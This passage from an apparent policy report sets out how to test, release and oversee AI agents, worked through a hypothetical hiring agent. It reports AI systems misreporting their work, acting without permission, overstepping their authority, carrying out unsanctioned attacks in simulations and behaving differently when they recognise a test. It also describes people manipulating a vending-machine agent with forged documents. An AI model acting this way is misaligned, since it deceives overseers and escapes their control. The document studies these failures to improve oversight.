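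An agent can also do its task well without respecting the law or the limits of its authority. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes in more detail the office vending machine mentioned earlier, in effect a small shop run by Claude. A tester who measured only profit would have missed two mistakes the agent made in the phase when the shop began to make money. It nearly agreed to a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered a member of staff a job as its security officer at less than California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

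### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to handle an application and gets each step right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. At 2,000 applications a month, about 190 would contain at least one error. To bring that down to 20 applications, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

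Some of these errors do no harm. When the hiring agent tried to book a slot that someone had just taken, it got an error message and chose another day. But nothing alerts it when it misreads a CV, so it carries the mistake into the score, the ranking and the rejection letter.

Errors are not usually independent, though. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter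 measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

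Testers need to repeat each test to find inconsistent answers, and also vary it to find blind spots, which are kinds of input the agent handles badly. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four variants. A tester who tried one variant, chosen at random, would have missed the problem in those groups three times out of four. The hiring agent's trouble with two-column CVs is a blind spot that a tester would not find by running the same one-column CV a thousand times.

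These percentages do not transfer directly to agents, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development and gave the models no tools. An agent might do better because it can check its work, or worse because it has more steps to get wrong. Scores also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the stricter measure when it reasoned at length, but 35.3% at low effort. If the hiring agent's provider tests it with long reasoning but sells it at low effort, the test results will not show how well the product performs as sold.

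### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the provider runs the hiring agent on 300 varied applications and finds no wrongful rejections. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 applications would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but cannot claim a much lower limit with the same confidence.

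If an agent completes *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a month at one employer | Failures a month at 500 employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 |
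| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.002 | 1 |

An agent that wrongfully rejects 20 people a month at one employer, as in the earlier examples, has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the tester finds one failure in 300, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate rises to about 1.6%, or 32 people a month.

Software can run thousands of trials overnight, but someone has to decide what the right result of each one should be. If a recruiter needs five minutes to judge each invented applicant, 3,000 trials take 250 hours of work and 3 million take 250,000 hours. The rule also assumes that the test applications resemble the real ones. If the provider leaves out two-column CVs, 30,000 trials without a failure won't show how the agent handles them.

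### Rare and severe harms

Trials before release cannot prove that an agent is safe from rare disasters, because they would have to run for too long. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. According to its figures, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

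Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles at the time. Even with no deaths, that distance could not have ruled out a death rate about 200 times the human one. Injuries are more common, so they are much easier to test for. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other ways to show safety and that regulation has to adapt as evidence comes in.

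The risk that the hiring agent leaks applicants' files poses a similar problem. To show that the chance of a leak at any one employer is below 1% a year, the provider would need 300 employer-years without a leak. With 500 customers, that would take about seven months, but it would put real applicants' files at risk. The customers' experiences also would not be independent, because every copy of the agent runs on the same model. And a year without a leak might mean only that nobody had tried to attack the agent. Limiting the agent to one application at a time protects applicants better than any realistic number of trials.

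### When the users change

Anthropic's shop shows how much a test result can depend on who is using the agent. In the original experiment at the company's San Francisco office, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most effective changes. In this phase, the shop rarely had a losing week.

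Some of the improvement may have occurred because the customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts. The company also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. This is a reason to be cautious about using one copy of a model to check another.

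In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* tried both versions in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, wrote an account that To Vima republished. The older version ran first and dealt with nearly 70 journalists. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. This version gave away the PlayStation 5 and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

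Gardhouse and colleagues attribute that loss to the improved system, but in Stern's account the improved version arrived only afterwards. It refused discounts for a while, then made everything free again after a reporter showed it forged minutes of a board meeting. So the version that had done well in Anthropic's offices also failed, though the best-known figure comes from the earlier version.

This was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic chose the newsroom because it wanted hostile users, and the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells. Both models are also well behind today's, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the trial had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. But applicants will also have a reason to fool the hiring agent. The provider's own staff have no such reason, so the provider could pay outsiders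 a bonus for every unsuitable CV they get past the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness is the AI Act performance requirement that comes closest to the real concern with agents. A robustness test for the shop would have included forged documents before the journalists tried them.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Simple clues can reveal the test, such as made-up addresses for every applicant, a mailbox with no old messages, or a task that looks like a published exercise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do.

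More trials do not solve this problem. If a model respects its limits only when it suspects a test, 30,000 clean trials show only how it behaves when it is suspicious, and the 3/*n* rule does not limit how often it could fail in real use. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as in the 2026 breaches, when they treated real companies as part of an exercise.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more for some faults than for others. A model that cannot read a two-column CV will probably misread it either way, but one that would search staff records when nobody was watching might hold back during a recognised test. The provider can reduce the clues by replaying past applications, with their data properly protected, in a copy of a real employer's system. It can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. If the agent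 opens more files when the signs are absent, the provider's other test results are too favourable. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### Who does the testing

Model developers run most tests of their own models, and agent providers test the finished product. Both know their systems best and can test them early, but they also want to sell them. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good result, though until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

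METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, so METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tests alone. METR used earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

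Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

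In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). It cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). These terms are an improvement on those for an earlier review, which assessed the company's work from its written report alone (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have blocked that whole review, though it removed nothing.

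Anthropic soon used its right to remove information. In November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain, and White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White declined to give the committee the missing material and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

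Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but they have some reason to, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In a separate review of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, tests and internal use. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact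 confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

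Funding also limits evaluators' independence. An evaluator that depends on one company for fees, access and permission to publish has several reasons to soften its criticism. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

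Government institutes avoid the problem of fees. The UK's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, and it can compare several companies' models in a way no single developer can. But it still needs access to the models, and White describes the relationship as a partnership.

All these arrangements apply to the companies that train models. Nobody is embedded at the hiring agent's provider, so employers depend mainly on the provider's tests and any trials the employers run themselves.

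### What a regulator can infer from a pass

Tests are good at finding common faults and faults that someone has thought to look for. In the earlier example, 8% of the hiring agent's rejections of two-column CVs were wrong, compared with 1.3% of all its rejections. If recruiters re-read 40 rejections of two-column CVs, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake, but only about a 42% chance if they pick 40 at random from all rejections. A list of likely weak points, such as the one in a risk assessment, can therefore be more useful than a larger sample.

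Comparing each CV's scores in the two layouts works even better, because a large difference is a fault whatever the correct score is.

Some tests require little statistics. If ordinary code is supposed to stop the agent from opening other applicants' files, the tester can try each route to the files and check whether the code blocks it. A successful attack also proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts it took, but a failed one shows only that one method did not work.

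| Test result | What a regulator may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No wrongful rejection in 300 varied applications | The rate is probably below 1% for similar applications | Up to 20 wrongful rejections a month, and more among kinds of CV that nobody tried |
| Same score for 200 CVs in one column and in two | This layout probably changes fewer than 1.5% of scores | Tables, scans and other layouts |
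| Agent could not open another applicant's file | The block works for the routes tested | New tools, new permissions and untested routes |
| Twenty hired attackers failed to extract data | Their methods do not work on this version | A better attacker |
| Similar selection rates for men and women | No large difference among the test applicants | Small differences, and the effect of an employer's own criteria |

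A regulator needs more than the word "passed" to interpret a test result. The provider should also report how many trials it ran and how many failed, who wrote the tasks, which model version and settings it used, what the agent could access, and whether it discarded any runs. If the provider tried 20 versions of the instructions and reported only the best, the score probably overstates the agent's performance, and the provider should repeat the test with new applications.

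A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass. It can justify a repair, a restriction or a decision not to release, as when OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after alignment tests. A pass applies only to the version tested, but once the provider has written 3,000 test applications and agreed on the right results, it can rerun them after every update for little more than the cost of computing. The provider should keep some applications secret from the people who adjust the agent, and add new ones whenever an employer finds a fault that the existing tests did not reveal.

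## Deciding whether to release

After testing, the hiring agent's provider could decide alone whether the results are good enough to release it, or a law could give an outside body or a regulator a say. More state control makes the decision depend less on a company that wants to sell the product, but requires the state to know much more about that product.

### The company decides

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, to do more complex work with less human help. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried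 to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. An employer who read only the agent's own account of its work might not notice either problem.

OpenAI said it shelved its newest model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

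A company usually records such decisions in a system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model that the company released instead, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An outsider would need to know the passing score, and when OpenAI set it, to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

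OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a proposal that would require developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors may be less careful. Companies do reach different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down.

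Jackson also cites a test of GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute published this on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI launched the model. If OpenAI had been required to wait for the institute's results, they would have come before the launch. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment.

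OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1, which a regulator without the same access might have missed. Letting the company decide whether to release a model is faster and draws on more knowledge, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company decided carefully or did what was convenient.

### Certifying against a standard

American carmakers also decide for themselves whether to release a vehicle, but they must apply a public standard. The manufacturer certifies, on a label attached to each vehicle, that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale, but it buys and tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls.

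Letting carmakers certify their own cars works well for brakes and airbags, because the standards specify how to test them and what result is good enough. The standards have covered much less of how well software drives. A carmaker can therefore certify an otherwise ordinary car with self-driving software without first showing NHTSA that the software drives safely.

The hiring agent's provider will be in much the same position under the EU's AI Act. "Conformity assessment" sounds like an outside examination, but for recruitment systems the provider does it alone, by a procedure called internal control. It must

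- check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
- examine the technical documentation to see whether the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight;
- check that the way it designed the agent, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent. The provider keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the first sale.

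European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Most of the standards were late. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry, while those on risk management, bias and cybersecurity were still working drafts. Without a standard, a provider certifies its agent using its own interpretation of phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy".

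### When an outside body must agree

The AI Act requires an outside assessment for two groups of high-risk systems. Regulated products, such as many medical devices, generally still go through the outside assessment that product law already requires, and the assessor also checks that they meet the AI requirements. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Providers in the other seven areas of Annex III, including employment, credit and education, assess their own systems (internal control).

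The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. For a biometric system, it audits the provider's quality management and examines the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If satisfied, it certifies the system for up to four years, and can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. If it refuses, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. Illinois's yearly audit also uses outsiders, but they report on a company's compliance and do not decide on releases.

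Notified bodies have missed serious problems. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the implants. EU medical device rules now require unannounced audits. A notified body for agents would need a similar power, such as running its own tests on the version that customers use. The provider would also choose the notified body and pay its fee.

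### Permission from a regulator

California requires permits for driverless cars on top of the federal self-certification. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Applicants must describe the roads and conditions the car can handle and show that they have insurance and a plan for dealing with the police. To charge passengers, a company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

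In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had hit her. The permits did not prevent the accident, but they let the state act quickly. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. It did not first have to prove in court that Cruise was liable. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars under the federal system.

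The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a fuller permission system, which the government says it aims to start in the second half of 2027. A vehicle must pass the "self-driving test", which requires that its maker designed it to travel without anyone watching the road ready to intervene, and that it can do so safely and legally. The government will set out safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

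The authorisation specifies the features that may drive the vehicle, and the places and circumstances in which they may do so. It also names an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime for the company to give false safety information.

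The law could treat the hiring agent similarly. An authorisation could allow it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs but not to reject school leavers, and could make the agent provider responsible for both its own code and the model. Naming one company would address the many-hands problem better than spreading the duty over three, provided its contract let it get information from the model developer. The British standard would also carry over, so the agent would have to do at least as well as careful and competent recruiters. Recruiters and the agent could judge the same CVs to test this.

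### Permission in stages

In its pilots of AI prescribing, Utah gives permission in steps. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that relaxes certain rules for one company for a limited time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant an agreement only if the agency that regulates the industry joins it. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists fines, compensation for users and time to correct breaches among the possible terms.

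Utah added three pilots in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In one, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

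The 3/*n* rule from the previous section gives an upper limit on the error rate after each stage. If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That much testing seems reasonable for acne creams, because most mistakes would be mild and a patient can stop using the cream. It would be far too little for a drug that kills one patient in a thousand if the AI overlooks an allergy.

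An earlier pilot with Doctronic covers prescription renewals. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because a system that handles blood pressure pills well may not handle antidepressants well. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but a regulator would also want to know how serious the disagreements are in the other 1%.

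In April 2026, when the Doctronic pilot had been public for more than three months, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A regulator that wants experts' objections to influence the stages of a pilot has to ask for them before the first patient takes part.

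Companies can release a model in stages without a regulator's involvement. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is long enough to find common faults but probably too short to find rare ones.

### Agents with no fixed purpose

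Cars and acne treatments have a clear purpose, so a regulator knows what to measure. A general office agent lacks one because its tasks might range from planning a trip to cancelling a supplier's contract. Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that better testing cannot solve this problem. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to identify the risks, and a narrower one misdescribes the product. An agent can also combine harmless actions into harmful sequences that nobody foresaw, and its actions can change how likely or severe a harm is.

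Faroldi proposes allowing such agents only in contexts narrow enough to assess, or else developing other ways to govern them. In a narrow context, such as a sandbox for a coding agent, an assessor can list what the agent must never do and estimate how likely it is to break each limit over a whole task. For the hiring agent, the list might include opening another applicant's file and writing to an outsider. One of Faroldi's measures adds up the possible violations, each weighted by its probability. An assessor should also weight each violation by its severity, because otherwise a wrongly moved meeting would count as much as a leaked file.

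Faroldi suggests designing general agents to treat legal rules as reasons for action, as people can. This is far from something a regulator could approve. Faroldi accepts that observers cannot reliably tell whether an agent really accepts a rule or only complies outwardly, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly at the simpler task of asking before going further.

Restricting the context is more practical, but it limits an agent's ability to do work that nobody planned for, which is why users buy a general agent. An agent can also behave badly in a narrow context, as the one running Anthropic's vending machine did. And an agent with separately approved permissions to read contracts and to send email can send the contracts to a competitor, so the regulator has to assess the permissions together.

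| Who decides | Example | Record | When the agent has no fixed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | GPT-6.1 Astra | System card or published reasons | Can cover any use, but the company sets the bar |
| The company, against a standard | US cars; the hiring agent in the EU | Declaration and technical documentation | Suits features that every agent needs, such as logs and an off-switch |
| An outside body | Biometric systems in the EU | Certificate | Adds an independent check, but still needs a standard |
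| A regulator | Self-driving vehicles in the UK | Authorisation with a named company and conditions | Works if the permission lists allowed tools, actions and places |
| A regulator, in stages | Acne prescriptions in Utah | Agreement and results of reviews | Produces evidence from real use, but each new use needs its own count |

A sensible combination would let providers certify the features common to all agents and would require permission only for dangerous actions. A provider could sell a general agent that drafts documents and books rooms, but the agent could not move large sums or delete a company's records until someone had assessed those actions. This would also cover the coding agent that deletes a production system, a case the EU's high-risk list leaves out. The approach depends on software outside the model to enforce these limits.

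### Slow approvals and captured regulators

Reviewing permit applications takes skilled people. Suppose 2,000 agents a year need a permit in one country, and each review takes an expert 30 working days. The reviews would take 60,000 working days a year, or about 270 full-time experts, not counting reviews of later changes, which the next section covers. With 50 experts, the backlog would grow by more than 1,600 agents a year. Automatically approving applications when the regulator misses a deadline would shorten the wait, but some agents would be approved without a completed review. Requiring permits for fewer agents makes more sense.

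Industry can also capture a regulator, so that the regulator serves the companies it oversees. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and use it to keep competitors out. A large AI company that already has a permit might well support requiring a test that costs $1 million, because a start-up could not afford it.

Regulators can also be captured by depending on the companies they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to rely on developers' staff, who know the models best. Utah's AI office faces a different tension because its objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation. The rule that another agency must agree is a partial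 safeguard.

These are reasons to limit what needs permission, publish the grounds for each decision and pay for independent experts. They are weaker reasons to leave the decision to the company, which has the same interest in a favourable answer and would not need to capture a regulator to get one.

### A staged release for the hiring agent

EU law will let the hiring agent's provider sell to all 500 employers on the day it completes its conformity assessment by internal control. Releasing the agent in three stages would put far fewer applicants at risk. The provider should finish the assessment before the first stage, because ranking current applicants earlier would be a real-world test that needs official approval and the applicants' consent.

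The provider has already limited the agent to one application at a time and arranged for recruiters to check rejections of two-column CVs. That leaves about 1,350 automatic rejections a month at each employer. The earlier assessment estimated that eight of these, about 0.6%, would be wrong. The provider decides in advance that a rate of 1% wrong rejections would be too high.

| Stage | What happens | Move forward if | Stop if |
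|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three employers, one month | The agent ranks applicants, but recruiters decide without seeing its results | At most 29 of its 4,050 proposed rejections are wrong | The agent gets past any block on files or email |
| 2. Twenty employers, 12 weeks | The agent holds each rejection for a day, and recruiters re-read 400 a week, chosen at random | At most 36 of the 4,800 re-read are wrong | Eight or more are wrong in one week, or the agent gets past a block |
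| 3. All 500 employers | Each employer re-reads two rejections a week | No further stage | Fifteen or more of the 1,000 are wrong in one week, or the agent gets past a block |

The limits for moving forward come from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, but they allow some errors. An agent with a 1% error rate would make about 40 mistakes in 4,050 rejections and would have only about a 4% chance of making 29 or fewer. An agent with a 0.6% error rate would have about an 87% chance of passing. With only one employer in the first stage, a good agent would fail about half the time.

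The weekly limit in the second stage has to stop the agent after a sudden fault, but not because of a few chance mistakes. At an error rate of 0.6%, recruiters would expect two or three mistakes among 400 rejections, and the chance of a false alarm over the 12 weeks is about 4%. If the rate jumped to 3%, they would have about a 91% chance of finding at least eight mistakes in the first week. By then the agent would have wrongly rejected about 190 people, though recruiters could still reverse some of those rejections during the one-day hold. At 500 employers, the agent would wrongly reject about 4,700 people in the same week.

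The provider should stop the agent after a single breach of a block, because the block is supposed to make the action impossible. It should also pause the agent if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators have used since 1978. In small groups, a low rate may be due to chance. An agent that normally selects 25% of applicants will select 20 or fewer out of 100 about 15% of the time by chance alone. The provider should therefore look more closely at the CVs before concluding that the agent discriminates.

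Even an agent that passes would wrongly reject about 4,000 people a month at 500 employers. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often recruiters wrongly reject people. To measure this during the first stage, the provider can have two recruiters separately judge a sample of the same CVs and a third settle their disagreements. If 2% of recruiters' rejections are wrong, the agent is an improvement, but if only 0.3% are, the provider should not go on to the second stage, even if the agent meets the limits in the table.

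The first stage takes about 500 hours of recruiters' time, which is what the three employers would have spent without the agent. The whole process delays full release by about four months. The provider's sales staff will want to shorten it, so none of them should have the power to restart the agent after a stop. For the same reason, the provider should record the limits before the first stage begins. No authority will require the stages, so employers can write them into their purchase contracts.

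## Overseeing a running agent, reporting incidents and assessing it again

A staged release reveals the faults that appear in an agent's first few months. After that, employers using the hiring agent have to notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time. Its provider may have to report what happened, and someone has to decide whether the last assessment still describes the agent.

### Who must be able to step in

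Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice unusual behaviour, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Under Article 26, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who needs a director's signature to reverse a bad rejection does not have that authority. If the employer has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the national authority. For recruitment, both articles apply from 2 December 2027.

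Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. The overseers' powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and Nannini and colleagues conclude that whether someone must approve an action first depends on the risk assessment. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a company can review actions afterwards, watch them as they happen or monitor the system as a whole. Nannini and colleagues think reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if it cannot be undone and the remaining risk would be unacceptable. The one-day hold on rejections suggested earlier is one way to address this concern.

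The agent should not control its own supervision. Training can reward a model for avoiding checks, and Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the computer's records showed they had not. The approval step should therefore be built into the software around the model, and the recruiter should check the database as well as the agent's summary. While the recruiter decides whether to approve a rejection, the agent can keep booking interviews for other vacancies, since those bookings don't depend on the decision.

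### Careless approval

Approval protects applicants only if the person approving pays attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs, some of them with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate judgements than those with the worse AI. The task was artificial, because the recruiters had to infer applicants' mathematical ability from CVs that revealed little about it. But the result suggests that people may supervise a more accurate hiring agent less carefully.

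People also adopt a system's bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one racial group. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. So an employer cannot assume that a recruiter will correct a discriminatory recommendation.

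Overseers can also miss problems that the machine doesn't flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to flag these events responded correctly to only 59%. This is the harder problem with the hiring agent, because it gives no warning when it misreads a CV.

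Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. For example, a recruiter who must approve 300 rejections in one morning could be blamed for mistakes they had no time to catch.

### How much reviewing the hiring agent needs

By the earlier estimate, a recruiter needs 125 hours a month, about three-quarters of a full-time job, to check all 1,500 monthly rejections at one employer, 20 of which are wrong. Checking one in ten takes 12.5 hours. Across all 500 employers, checking every rejection takes 62,500 hours a month, and checking one in ten takes 6,250.

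| Check | Hours a month at one employer | Wrongful rejections found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rejection, five minutes each | 125 | Up to 20 |
| Every rejection, 30 seconds each | 12.5 | Unknown |
| One in ten, chosen at random | 12.5 | About 2 |
| The 150 rejections of two-column CVs | 12.5 | Up to 12 |

A recruiter who glances at every rejection for 30 seconds spends as much time in total as one who reads a tenth of them properly, at five minutes each. Glancing at all of them looks more thorough in an audit but may well catch fewer wrong rejections.

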